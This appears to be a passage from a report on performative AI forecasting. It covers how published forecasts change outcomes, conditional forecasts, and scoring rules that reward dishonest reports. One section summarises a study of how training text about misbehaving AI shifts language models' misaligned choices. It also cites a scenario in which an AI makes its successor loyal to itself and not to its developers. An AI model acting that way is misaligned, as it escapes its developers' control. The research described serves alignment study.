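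Here is an invented example. An AI milestone has a 20% chance of happening by a certain date if nobody publishes a forecast. Investors read forecasts, so publishing p raises the chance to 0.20 + 0.30p. A forecaster who ignores this and publishes 20% will be wrong, because the chance is now 26%. The consistent forecast solves the equation

p = 0.20 + 0.30p, which gives p = 0.20 / 0.70, or about 28.6%.

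Suppose legislators read the forecasts instead and slow the research, so that publishing a forecast of p lowers the chance to 0.20 − 0.30p. Publishing 20% would cut the chance to 14%, and the consistent forecast is 0.20 / 1.30, or about 15.4%.

The forecaster can also reach these answers by trial and error on paper. In the first case, publishing 20% would lead to 26%, publishing 26% would lead to 27.8%, and publishing 27.8% would lead to 28.3%, which is close to the answer. But she cannot work out the strength of the response, 0.30, on paper. The table shows how much the answers depend on it.

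| Change in the chance for each point of published probability | Consistent forecast |
| --- | --- |
| −0.60 | 12.5% |
| −0.30 | 15.4% |
| −0.05 | 19.0% |
| None | 20.0% |
| +0.05 | 21.1% |
| +0.30 | 28.6% |
| +0.60 | 50.0% |

The outcome's response to publication hardly matters if it is only one or two points, since AI forecasters usually disagree by much more than that, but a strong response matters a great deal, especially when the forecast is self-fulfilling.

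### When no forecast fits, or several do

Institutions often react only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a government will restrict automated AI research if the published chance of the milestone exceeds 25%. The chance is 10% with the restrictions and 30% without them. If the forecaster publishes a number above 25%, the government acts and the chance falls to 10%. If she publishes 25% or less, the government does nothing and the chance is 30%, so no number she could publish would be correct.

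Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can overcome even this problem if they only aim to be right on average. A calibrated forecaster's 25% forecasts come true a quarter of the time. In the example, she could choose her forecast at random, publishing 25% three times out of four and slightly more than 25% otherwise. The government would then act a quarter of the time, and the milestone would happen 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25% of the time. With Perdomo's method, she does not need to know the response function. She publishes a forecast, sees what happens, adjusts and repeats. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves her error.

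The method would suit a lender that scores thousands of borrowers, but it is of little use for forecasting AGI, because the first arrival of AGI is a single event. Readers would also be right to distrust an institute that chose its headline number at random.

Perdomo also shows that a forecaster who insists on calibration can make an event as hard to predict as possible. In his example, the event's chance is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A calibrated forecaster ends up publishing forecasts near 50%, so the event becomes a coin toss and her average squared error is 0.25. If she had published 0%, the chance would have been 1%, she would have been right 99 times out of 100, and her average squared error would have been 0.01.

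A correct forecast can also cause great harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of death. Doctors who see a very high risk may withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the prediction looks accurate. Models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital can have the opposite effect, because a warning prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The prediction is then wrong, but the patient is better off. Someone who forecasts an AI catastrophe should likewise hope that the warning leads people to prevent it.

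A steep response creates a different difficulty, because more than one forecast can be consistent. Suppose investors ignore published chances of up to 20%, so the milestone's real chance stays at 10%, but invest so heavily once the published chance reaches 80% that the real chance becomes 90%. Between those levels, each extra point of published probability adds one and a third points to the real chance. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are then all consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts are stable, but the 50% forecast is not, because publishing 51% would produce a real chance slightly above 51%, and further corrections would carry the forecast up to 90%.

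Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that more than one such stable prediction can exist, and that a stable prediction need not be the most accurate one available. In the example, the forecaster could not decide whether to publish 10% or 90% from evidence about the technology, however much she had. She would in effect be choosing the outcome, and a rule that rewarded accuracy might even encourage her to steer it. It would be more honest to publish both numbers, each with the investment decision that leads to it.

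### Why the response is hard to measure

After publishing a forecast, a forecaster sees only one outcome. If the milestone arrives on time, she cannot tell whether it would have done so had she not published.

More forecasts do not necessarily make the effect of publication easier to estimate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that if a forecast is a fixed function of the evidence, data on forecasts and outcomes cannot separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the evidence. For example, when AI models suddenly do much better on a difficult test, forecasters bring their dates forward and investors buy more chips. The investors may be responding to the forecasts or to the test results.

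Separating the effect of a published forecast from the effect of the evidence behind it requires forecasts that sometimes differ when the evidence does not. Random variation would provide such differences, and rounding might too. If an institute publishes only multiples of ten, readers will see 30% when its analysts believe 34%, and 40% when they believe 36%. The evidence is almost the same in both cases, so a large difference in how people react probably comes from the published number. The institute has to record what it published and when. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider predictions about many people, such as borrowers or pupils, and an institute that updates its AGI forecast twice a year would need decades to collect a useful sample.

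It is more practical to measure the steps between publication and outcome:

- Readers' beliefs before and after. The best version is an experiment in which a random half of a group of officials or investors sees the forecast, and everyone answers the same questions about what they expect and what they plan to do.
- Citations in decisions, such as bills, budgets, minutes and fundraising documents. They prove that somebody noticed the forecast, but people also cite whatever supports a decision they have already made.
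- Staggered release, in which some readers get the forecast earlier than others and the forecaster compares what the two groups do in the meantime.

French elections once provided a natural experiment in staggered release, because some overseas territories voted after exit polls from the rest of the country had come out. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) describes a study by Morton and colleagues that used a voting reform to measure the effect and found that the early results reduced turnout in those territories by 12 percentage points. An AI institute could stagger a release deliberately by sending an estimate to a random half of the legislators on its mailing list a month before the rest. It should not do this with investors, who could trade on the early copy.

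### Election odds and the decision to vote

Westwood and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether election forecasts discourage people from voting. A small lead in the polls can mean a high chance of winning, and in their example a candidate polling at 55% has an 87% chance. They showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race, as a vote share, a chance of winning, or both. People who saw the 55% share expected the candidate to win 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw only the 87% chance expected 64.6%. Yet about 93% of every group said they would vote.

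Those answers had no consequences for the people who gave them, so the researchers put money at stake in a second experiment. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and randomly assigned them to teams for five rounds. Players could pay $1 to vote, which improved their team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it did not. Before deciding, players saw a vote share and a probability of winning. The researchers had picked both at random, so neither was real evidence. A probability 20 points away from 50% reduced voting by 3.4%, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9%. The vote share had no detectable effect.

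The paper started a public argument, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said that people in the first experiment were underconfident and that this contradicted the paper's theory. Gelman could not find the evidence for this, but the paper does report that people who saw an 87% chance of victory put it at only about 70%. The finding damages the theory less than Silver thought, because the same people expected a landslide, and someone who expects a landslide may well stay at home.

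Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had studied the same question and found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people across four studies. Westwood and colleagues replied that little could be learned from intentions when nearly everyone claims they will vote. Urminsky also pointed out that probabilities distort people's beliefs most in lopsided races, where a large number of people would have to abstain to change the winner. Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

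The game is good evidence that a published probability can change a decision that costs money. It is weaker evidence about real elections, in which voters have loyalties, neighbours and weeks of other news. The researchers found no sign that it mattered whether a player's team was ahead or behind, so if supporters of both candidates read the same forecasts, turnout might fall without changing who wins. But Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts hurt Clinton in 2016 because the forecasts' readers were mostly on the left.

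A few powerful readers may matter more than the average one. James Comey, then FBI director, said his certainty that Clinton would win had influenced his decision to tell Congress he was reopening the investigation into her emails. The influence of AI forecasts probably also depends on a small number of executives and officials, so a survey of ordinary readers would miss it.

On election night in 2018, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial vote counts briefly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives at 60%. Their odds on a betting site rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Because the forecast was mistaken, traders seem to have responded to it rather than to the facts, though some may have independently misread the partial counts.

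### How an AI forecast could change events

An AI forecast could affect what happens by at least four routes.

| Route | Likely effect | What a forecaster could measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | AI arrives sooner | Mentions in fundraising documents and spending plans |
| Racing | AI arrives sooner, with less care | Mentions in the strategy papers of companies and governments |
| Precaution | AI arrives later, or more safely | Mentions in bills, hearings and budgets for testing |
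| Training data | AI models behave more like those in the forecast | Behaviour of models trained with and without the text |

Investment takes time to have an effect, because a company has to raise money, order chips and build data centres. A forecast for next year therefore has little chance of fulfilling itself through investment, while a forecast for five years away has much more. However, a company that predicts what its own model will do next year also decides how much computing power to give it, so its forecast may be closer to a plan.

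Publishing a forecast can make one of its predicted outcomes more likely and another less likely. If *AI 2027* excited investors and frightened regulators, for example, powerful AI might arrive early but without the catastrophe in the story. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the effect of publication separately for each outcome, rather than ask whether the forecast as a whole will be self-fulfilling.

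Kokotajlo discussed all four routes in an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun. He was seriously worried about the first two. He expected AI companies to put *AI 2027* in investor presentations, raise more money and go faster. He also thought they would use it to justify cutting corners on safety, by saying "But China!" or pointing to a less careful competitor. He said the possibility kept him awake at night "a bit".

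He defended publication on two grounds. First, he doubted that *AI 2027* made much difference to the companies' fundraising or behaviour, because they were looking for reasons to do what they already wanted to do and would have found others without it. Second, he thought the benefits were worth the risk, because people who understood where AI was heading might steer away from the dangers. He compared the situation to a bus heading for a cliff, where it would be silly for the passengers to keep quiet in case the driver hit the accelerator, since their best hope was to make him brake.

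The two arguments are compatible only if the scenario hardly affects companies but strongly affects the public and its representatives. Even then, the story can alarm legislators about China as well as about AI, and Kokotajlo gave no reason to expect alarm about AI to outweigh alarm about China. Politicians' citations could provide some evidence. His argument would look stronger if they mostly cited *AI 2027* to support safety tests than if they mostly cited it to support beating China.

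### Forecasts as training data

Sun also asked Kokotajlo about training data. A language model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people might come to treat deception as normal for an AI, and imitate it. Kokotajlo took this criticism much less seriously. If stories in the training data could make an AI seize power, he said, its developers understood so little that something else would probably go wrong. He compared them to engineers who find raccoons living in a moon rocket and should remove them, but shouldn't let anyone board the rocket.

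In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect exists by training four versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion parameters), each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The versions differed only in what the training text said about AI. One used ordinary web text. Another used text with most of the material about AI removed, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The remaining two used text with added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

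They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers intended. They based one scenario on a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI system designs its successor to be loyal to it instead of to the company. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

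| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected what these models chose. For forecasts that describe AI misbehaving, the results are less alarming than the comparison between the first two rows suggests. Adding many documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points, and had no effect on questions the documents did not cover. After further training of the kind developers use to make models helpful and safe, the model given these documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more examples of bad behaviour may be easier to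 correct later, though they report that other ways of adding such text caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

The benefit of the good examples lasted through the further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The experiment cannot measure the influence of any single forecast. The researchers added nearly 3,000 documents for each question in the first set, and even a famous scenario, with all the articles about it, makes up a far smaller share of a model's training text. The models also chose between two written answers, which is much easier than carrying out a long deception. The experiment does suggest that developers can deal with the problem better than forecasters can, because developers can add good examples or filter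 out bad ones without anyone having to stop publishing warnings. Kokotajlo was right about who is responsible for the problem, but too quick to treat the effect as a sign of unusual carelessness, since it appeared in models that the researchers trained by fairly standard methods.

### Publishing an estimate of influence

Of the eight bodies, the AI Futures Project has at least commented publicly on its own influence. But Kokotajlo gave no number or time limit for his view that the scenario makes little difference to companies, so nobody can check it later.

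Several of the other bodies could produce better evidence with little extra work. The Forecasting Research Institute already questions panels of experts, and could show a prominent forecast to a random half of them before asking everyone for their own. AI Impacts could ask researchers which forecasts they have read, although people who expect AGI soon may read more about it. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report could follow up citations of the report in government documents. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the best position, because they know whether a published date affected their own spending plans.

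A forecaster with no data can still use Fybish and Susnjak's matrix to give a rough rating of how strongly a prediction is likely to influence its environment and how severe the consequences would be. Estimating the effect as a range in percentage points is better, because the forecaster has to state the assumptions behind the range and others can dispute them.

Northgate Forecasts, the invented group that gave a 35% chance that AI agents will settle most complaints to large British banks by the end of 2029, might work out its range like this:

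1. It shows the forecast to a random half of a sample of bank managers. Those who see it raise their own estimates by 5 points more than the others do.
2. It finds that about half of the managers who buy such systems have read the forecast, so the average rise across all of them is 2.5 points.
3. It guesses from past purchases that each point of extra confidence among managers adds 0.2 points to the chance of the outcome. Publication therefore adds about 0.5 points by this route.
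4. It guesses that regulators who read the forecast might insist on human review of complaints, which would lower the chance by between 0 and 3 points.

The total effect lies between −2.5 and +0.5 points. Northgate could publish this statement beside the forecast:

> We think publishing this forecast will change the chance of the outcome by between −3 and +1 percentage points. Bank managers may buy AI agents sooner because of it, and regulators may demand more human review. We measured the effect on managers' beliefs and guessed the rest. In a year we will report how often regulators have cited the forecast.

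The third and fourth steps are guesses, and the real effect could easily be twice as large. Even so, the range is small enough for Northgate to leave the 35% unchanged. If the range had been 15 points in either direction, a single probability would not have been much use to readers, and Northgate would have done better to publish a separate forecast for each way banks and regulators might respond.

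## Forecasting separately for each response

A conditional forecast is a probability that applies only if a named event or decision happens. A forecaster who expects publication to provoke a response can give the probability of the outcome under each possible response, instead of a single number that combines them.

Northgate Forecasts, the invented group, could split up its 35% forecast about AI agents and bank complaints as follows:

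1. It names the responses. The one that matters most is a rule requiring human review of complaints, so its two branches are "regulators introduce the rule by the end of 2027" and "they do not".
2. It gives a probability under each response: 15% with the rule and 40% without it.
3. If readers want one overall figure, it also gives a probability for each response. Northgate thinks the rule has a 20% chance, and 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 40% = 35%.

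If the report alarms regulators and the chance of the rule rises to 60%, the overall chance falls to 25%, so the published 35% is ten points too high. The 15% and the 40% are still right, because publication has only changed how likely each is to apply.

Some readers don't need the third step. A regulator deciding whether to write the rule can compare 15% with 40% without Northgate's guess about what she will decide, but a bank choosing how many staff to train needs that guess.

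### An epidemic that no single forecast fits

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that forecasting separately for each response can solve a problem that no single forecast can. In their simplified example, a forecaster publishes the chance of many COVID-19 cases. If the number is above 50%, the authorities impose social distancing and there are few cases. If it is 50% or lower, they do nothing and there are many. Publishing 60% therefore makes the chance zero, and publishing 40% makes it 100%, so no single number is a fixed point that remains accurate once published.

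A conditional forecast avoids this problem. The forecaster says that a large number of cases is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The authorities compare the two predictions, impose distancing, and see few cases, as predicted.

The same solution works when a government restricts AI research once a published forecast crosses a threshold. The forecaster publishes one probability if the restrictions are imposed and another if they are not, and both are correct whatever the government does.

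Forecasting separately for each response works if the outcome no longer depends on the forecast once the response is fixed. Boeken and colleagues say this condition holds when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. They also prove that without this condition, a forecaster who knows only which variables can influence which, and not how strongly, cannot be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists.

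A forecast can easily affect the outcome by a route that the forecaster has left out. If bank managers buy AI agents sooner because they read Northgate's report, the 40% will be too low even if regulators never act. Northgate would have to treat early buying as a second response and give a probability for each of the four combinations. With three or four routes, the list becomes too long to be useful, so a forecaster has to leave out the routes with little effect and accept a small error.

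Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a group that limited its COVID-19 forecasts to periods too brief for new public health measures to make much difference. Similarly, a forecast of what AI models will be able to do next month doesn't need a separate estimate for the case where a treaty is signed.

### When the response is a symptom of fast progress

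The requirement that nothing else influence both the response and the outcome is easy to overlook. In an invented example, AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Governments sign an agreement to slow progress in 80% of the fast futures and 20% of the slow ones. The agreement halves the chance of a milestone, from 60% to 30% if progress is fast and from 10% to 5% if it is slow. The table gives the counts for 1,000 such futures.

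| Progress | Agreement | Futures | Futures that reach the milestone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Yes | 400 | 120 |
| Fast | No | 100 | 60 |
| Slow | Yes | 100 | 5 |
| Slow | No | 400 | 40 |

Of the 500 futures with an agreement, 125 reach the milestone, or 25%. Of the 500 without one, 100 do, or 20%. A minister who saw only those two percentages would think that the agreement made the milestone more likely, although it halves the chance in every future. The percentages are misleading because AI was already progressing fast in most of the futures with an agreement.

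If governments imposed the agreement in all 1,000 futures, 150 of the fast ones and 25 of the slow ones would reach the milestone, or 17.5% of the total, compared with 35% if they imposed it in none.

An investor who learns that governments have signed should use the 25%, since the signing is evidence that progress is fast. The minister deciding whether to sign should compare 17.5% with 35%. If a forecaster publishes "25% if there is an agreement" without saying which of these readers it is for, the minister will probably misuse it, even though it is true.

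Publishing the 25% forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose it frightens governments into signing in 80% of the slow futures too. Then 800 futures have an agreement and 140 of those reach the milestone, so the chance given an agreement falls to 17.5%. It falls because signing is no longer evidence of fast progress. The agreement itself works as it did before, so the minister's two numbers would not change.

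### How to ask for the effect of a decision

To get the minister's numbers from a panel of forecasters, a question has to tell them to ignore what the response would reveal about the world. It could read like this:

> Imagine that on 1 March 2027 the United States and China start enforcing a limit on the computing power any company may use to train an AI model, and that they keep enforcing it until 2030. They agreed to it as part of a trade deal, for reasons unconnected with AI, so it is not evidence about how fast AI is progressing. Everything before that date happens as you now expect. What is the chance that the milestone happens by the end of 2029?

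A second question would be the same except that the trade deal contains no limit and neither country adopts one before 2030. Each question specifies who acts, what they do, when they start and how long it lasts, because a limit that governments abandon after three months would hardly delay anything. The sentence about the trade deal is the important part, because without it a careful forecaster would reason that governments agree to such limits only when they are alarmed, and would answer 25%.

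However, nobody can ever score the answers, because governments that actually sign an agreement will have real reasons for signing. A question about what happens if governments sign for any reason can be scored once they sign, but its answer misleads the minister.

Forecasters can get much of the benefit of both by also splitting the forecast according to how fast AI is progressing just before the decision. They would publish all four of the example's probabilities, 60%, 30%, 10% and 5%, and could score whichever one applied. Weighting them by today's equal chances of fast and slow progress gives the minister her 35% and 17.5%. But this works only if the measure of progress captures everything that affects both the decision and the milestone. If governments sign because of secret test results that the measure misses, the same mistake recurs.

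Choosing the response at random would solve the problem completely, because nobody could infer anything about AI from the choice. No government will decide on a treaty this way, but a company could randomize smaller decisions, such as which half of its customers gets a new coding agent first. Forecasters could then predict the results for each half.

Only one of the possible responses happens, however well a forecaster words the question. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish between being right about responses that can occur and about those that cannot.

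### A central bank that forecasts its own decisions

Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, has to predict inflation. Inflation depends on interest rates, and the bank sets its main interest rate partly in response to what it predicts.

Until November 2005 the bank handled this by assuming that its rate would stay the same or follow the path implied by market prices. A forecast made on the first assumption can be correct and still rather useless. If it shows inflation climbing to 4% at an unchanged rate, for example, it describes a future everybody expects the bank to prevent. That November the bank began publishing the rate it expected to set over the next three years. Its governor said in *A decade of forward guidance in Norway* (Olsen 2014) that the bank had concluded its view of the economy would be easier to interpret, evaluate and communicate if it rested on a rate path the bank considered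 appropriate.

The bank publishes the path beside its forecasts for inflation and the output gap, which is how far the economy is above or below its normal capacity. Bands around each line show the uncertainty, including uncertainty about the bank's own rate, which it will change if the economy doesn't develop as expected. Olsen also showed how the 2012 forecasts would have looked under different policies. If the bank had cared only about returning inflation to its target, it would have cut its rate sharply and kept it near zero for a while, and inflation would have risen fairly fast. Giving weight to output and employment too meant a somewhat higher rate and a slower return to the target.

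Traders take notice of the interest rate path a central bank publishes. In *Forward guidance through interest rate projections*, Brubakk, ter Ellen and Xu (2017) measured how market rates in Norway and Sweden moved around announcements, and separated the surprise in the current rate from the change in what traders expected later. The published path explained up to 47% of that change in expectations.

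It is less clear that publishing a rate path makes traders' expectations more accurate. Syrstad and Rime (2014), in *Norges Bank's endogenous interest rate path*, compared the bank's path with market forecasts in 22 reports, by total error over all the quarters ahead. The bank was the most accurate 10 times, the market on the day before publication 9 times, and the market on the day after only 3 times. Although the bank sets the rate, it did not do systematically better even a few months ahead. Syrstad and Rime largely blame the financial crisis, because the forecasts were of a market rate that includes a risk premium the bank doesn't control. Rime, Natvik and Syrstad (2019) later examined market forecast errors in both countries and found that only actual policy decisions, not what central banks said about future policy, improved the market's response to information.

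A common worry is that people will mistake such a path for a promise. Olsen replied that analysts usually predict fairly accurately how the bank will revise its path, which they could not do if they thought it was fixed. In 2011, traders expected much lower rates than the bank did and hardly changed their expectations when it published its path, perhaps because they did not find it credible. The bank then lowered its path in 2012 and 2013, bringing it closer to traders' expectations. This is reassuring about professional traders, but we can infer little from it about how a newspaper reader would interpret a date for AGI.

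Most AI forecasters cannot copy Norges Bank, because they don't control the response. AI companies partly control it, so Anthropic or OpenAI could publish its intended pace of development beside its forecasts and say which test results would make it slow down. This would reveal some of its plans to competitors, a drawback that a central bank does not face.

### What happened to the COVID-19 scenarios

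The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, is a closer model for independent forecasters. It asked four to nine teams at a time to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead, under four scenarios that its organisers agreed with public health officials. The scenarios usually combined two questions with two possible answers each. One might be whether regulators would authorise vaccines for children, and the other whether a new variant would spread easily. This separates what people decide from what they cannot control. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, 11 of the first 16 rounds varied vaccination.

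Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated the hub's 14 public rounds of projections. A projection can be bad because its scenario did not happen or because the model would have been wrong even if it had, so they assessed the two separately. First they compared the scenario assumptions with what happened. For 14 of the 19 pairs of high and low assumptions they had data to check, the true value fell between the two for most of the period.

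In half of the rounds, however, the assumptions failed when an unanticipated variant took over, on average 22 weeks into the projections. The teams also needed about five weeks to produce results after settling the scenarios, and Omicron arrived while they were working on one round, which the hub never released. Later rounds did better by allowing for a generic variant that could evade immunity, rather than a particular known one.

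Howerton and colleagues then graded the projections for the weeks when a scenario was still close to reality. A range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time contained it about 79% of the time when the hub combined the teams' projections, and about 40% of the time for a typical single team. The combined projections were 39% to 58% better than assuming the epidemic would stay at its current level, but worse than another group's forecasts, which covered only the next four weeks and so had newer data. They also showed growth in just 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

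These results support conditional forecasting in general, but they are much weaker evidence for its main purpose, which is to estimate how much a response would change the outcome. A health department deciding on a vaccine, for example, wants to know how many admissions it would prevent, which is the difference between two scenarios. Howerton and colleagues did not try to assess those differences, and they lacked the data to check the assumptions about measures such as distancing. The scenario closest to reality did not always have the best projections either, so the hub's projections were sometimes accurate despite wrong assumptions. Officials did use the comparisons, and two rounds directly informed the American decision to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022, but nobody has shown that the projected benefit was the right size.

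An AI forecaster should choose responses that leave a public record, so that people can later tell which branch occurred. Each set of branches also needs an expiry date, or at least a review when something happens that none of them allowed for.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward its dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company that built it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Readers could not tell whether these dates allowed for governments slowing the research down.

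The AI Futures Project explained in August that its supplementary documents had implied an allowance for non-technical delays, but that the forecasters hadn't thought much about it and some had assumed the opposite. It decided to make its future forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". The April and August dates may therefore not be forecasts of quite the same thing.

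Forecasters can still adjust for technical doubts under the new condition. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of obstacles the model might have missed. Under the new condition, he should not lower it further to account for a possible treaty.

The team argues that a forecast that assumes no slowdown is more informative than a guess at how likely various slowdowns are. This is a good argument for readers deciding whether to slow AI down, since they need to know what happens if they do nothing. But they also need a forecast of what happens if they act, and the team doesn't provide one. Like the forecasts Norges Bank made before 2005, which assumed an unchanged interest rate, the team's forecast will look wrong if somebody responds.

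A response has become a realistic possibility. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development deliberately. On 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. His forecasts assume that nobody intervenes, but senators can help choose a response. If they slow AI down and the automated coder arrives in 2033, people will say that he was wrong, even though his forecast didn't cover that case.

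"Technically feasible" is also a slightly odd name for the condition. Taken literally, it means companies build data centres as fast as engineers can manage, whatever the cost, but the project's model uses estimates of how investment will actually grow. "If nobody deliberately slows AI down" would be closer to what the team seems to mean. A shortage of money could also delay AI without anyone intending it, so that case should have its own branch. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) works through such a case, using OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending on computing up to 2030 to estimate how much a slowdown would delay growth in the length of task that models can complete. The researchers call the scenario primarily illustrative.

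### Adding the missing branch

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second scenario, describes a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The project chose 2040 as part of the plan it recommends, so the ten-year gap does not supply the missing estimate of what a typical agreement would achieve. The project's forecasters could also publish a probability that governments will follow the plan, which would supply the optional third step of the method. Kokotajlo has already changed his mind once about how likely that is, according to Lawfare's description of a podcast interview with him.

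A separate forecast for a response requires a precise definition of that response, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, comes close to providing one. It defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction create AIs above a specified level of capability. A forecaster would still have to specify the jurisdiction, the level and the date. The jurisdiction could matter a great deal, because Chinese developers might carry on under an American law but not under an agreement between the two countries.

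The project is well placed to produce the numbers because its model now simulates the leading company's training runs explicitly, partly so that the team can predict the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. A simulation also avoids the mistake of treating an agreement as a sign of fast progress. The team can generate 1,000 futures, then rerun them all with less computing power, whether progress is fast or slow, as in the calculation that gave the minister 17.5% and 35%. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the policy, if the model is right about how computing power drives progress.

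Conditioning on a response is different from conditioning on another outcome, because people can choose how to respond. The AI Futures Project also estimates how long it will take, once there is an automated coder, for an AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. This helps readers follow the forecasters' reasoning, but nobody can decide to have an automated coder arrive in 2028 the way a government can decide to limit training. Of the eight bodies, the project gives the clearest example of a forecast conditional on how people respond, though it has so far committed to only one branch.

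Organizations that survey panels would mostly need to reword their questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a question about how large an impact AI will have had by 2040. A panelist could give a low answer because they expect slow technical progress, or because they expect fast progress and strict laws. Asking the same panel again, on the assumption that governments impose no limits on training before 2040, would show which reason each panelist had.

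## Scoring forecasts that may have changed the outcome

The usual methods of scoring probability forecasts against what happens assume that publishing a forecast didn't affect the outcome. If it did, a forecaster can sometimes get a better score by publishing a probability she doesn't believe.

### Why the Brier score normally rewards honesty

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

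Suppose the real chance is q and the forecaster publishes p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest for a coin toss, and normally the forecaster cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is her error, which disappears only if she publishes the real chance. She therefore scores best by publishing what she believes. Statisticians call any scoring rule with this property "proper".

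The argument works only if q stays the same whatever she publishes. John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring, writing that the forecaster must not be able to "influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken et al.).

### When a false forecast scores better

Suppose an AI milestone has a 20% chance of happening, and that the chance moves halfway towards the probability the forecaster publishes. The table splits her expected score into its two parts.

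| Published forecast | Chance after publication | Unpredictability | Forecaster's error | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.1275 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast of 20% is perfectly accurate, but it gets the worst score of the three. If the forecaster publishes 0%, she is off by ten points, which worsens her score by only 0.01, but she also makes the milestone less likely and so easier to predict, which improves her score by 0.07. If the chance had been 80%, publishing 100% would have given her the best score.

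The example uses the "drift" model from Chan (2022), *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, in which the chance moves towards the forecast. In the paper's other model, "reversion", a very confident forecast moves the chance towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. With a starting chance of 20%, a forecast of 0% would then raise the chance to 50%. The forecaster would get her best score by publishing about 32%, after which the chance would be about 24%.

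Chan proves that in both models no proper scoring rule makes it best to report the original chance, unless that chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. Fines for dishonesty don't fully solve the problem. Chan imagines an auditor who is more likely to catch a forecaster the further her report is from the truth. In the drift example, if the fine equals the difference between the best and worst possible Brier scores, she publishes 5%. A fine three times as large makes her publish 15%, but no fine is large enough to make her publish 20%.

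Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and keeping the audit. She then gains nothing by making events more predictable, and her only incentive is to avoid the fine. But the auditor needs to know the true chance, and nobody knows it for AGI. Chan concedes this, and also that it is unclear what counts as manipulation. In the reversion model, for instance, a forecaster who publishes the original 20% raises the chance to about 31%, so the report Chan treats as honest becomes wrong as soon as people read it.

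A more modest audit would compare what forecasters publish with what they privately believe. Chan mentions that investigators can subpoena a financial institution's documents to see whether it misreported a figure. An auditor could likewise check the dates an AI company forecasts publicly against those in its spending plans. This would catch a company that publishes dates it doesn't believe, but not one that has sincerely convinced itself of a wrong date.

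### How far the incentive can push a report

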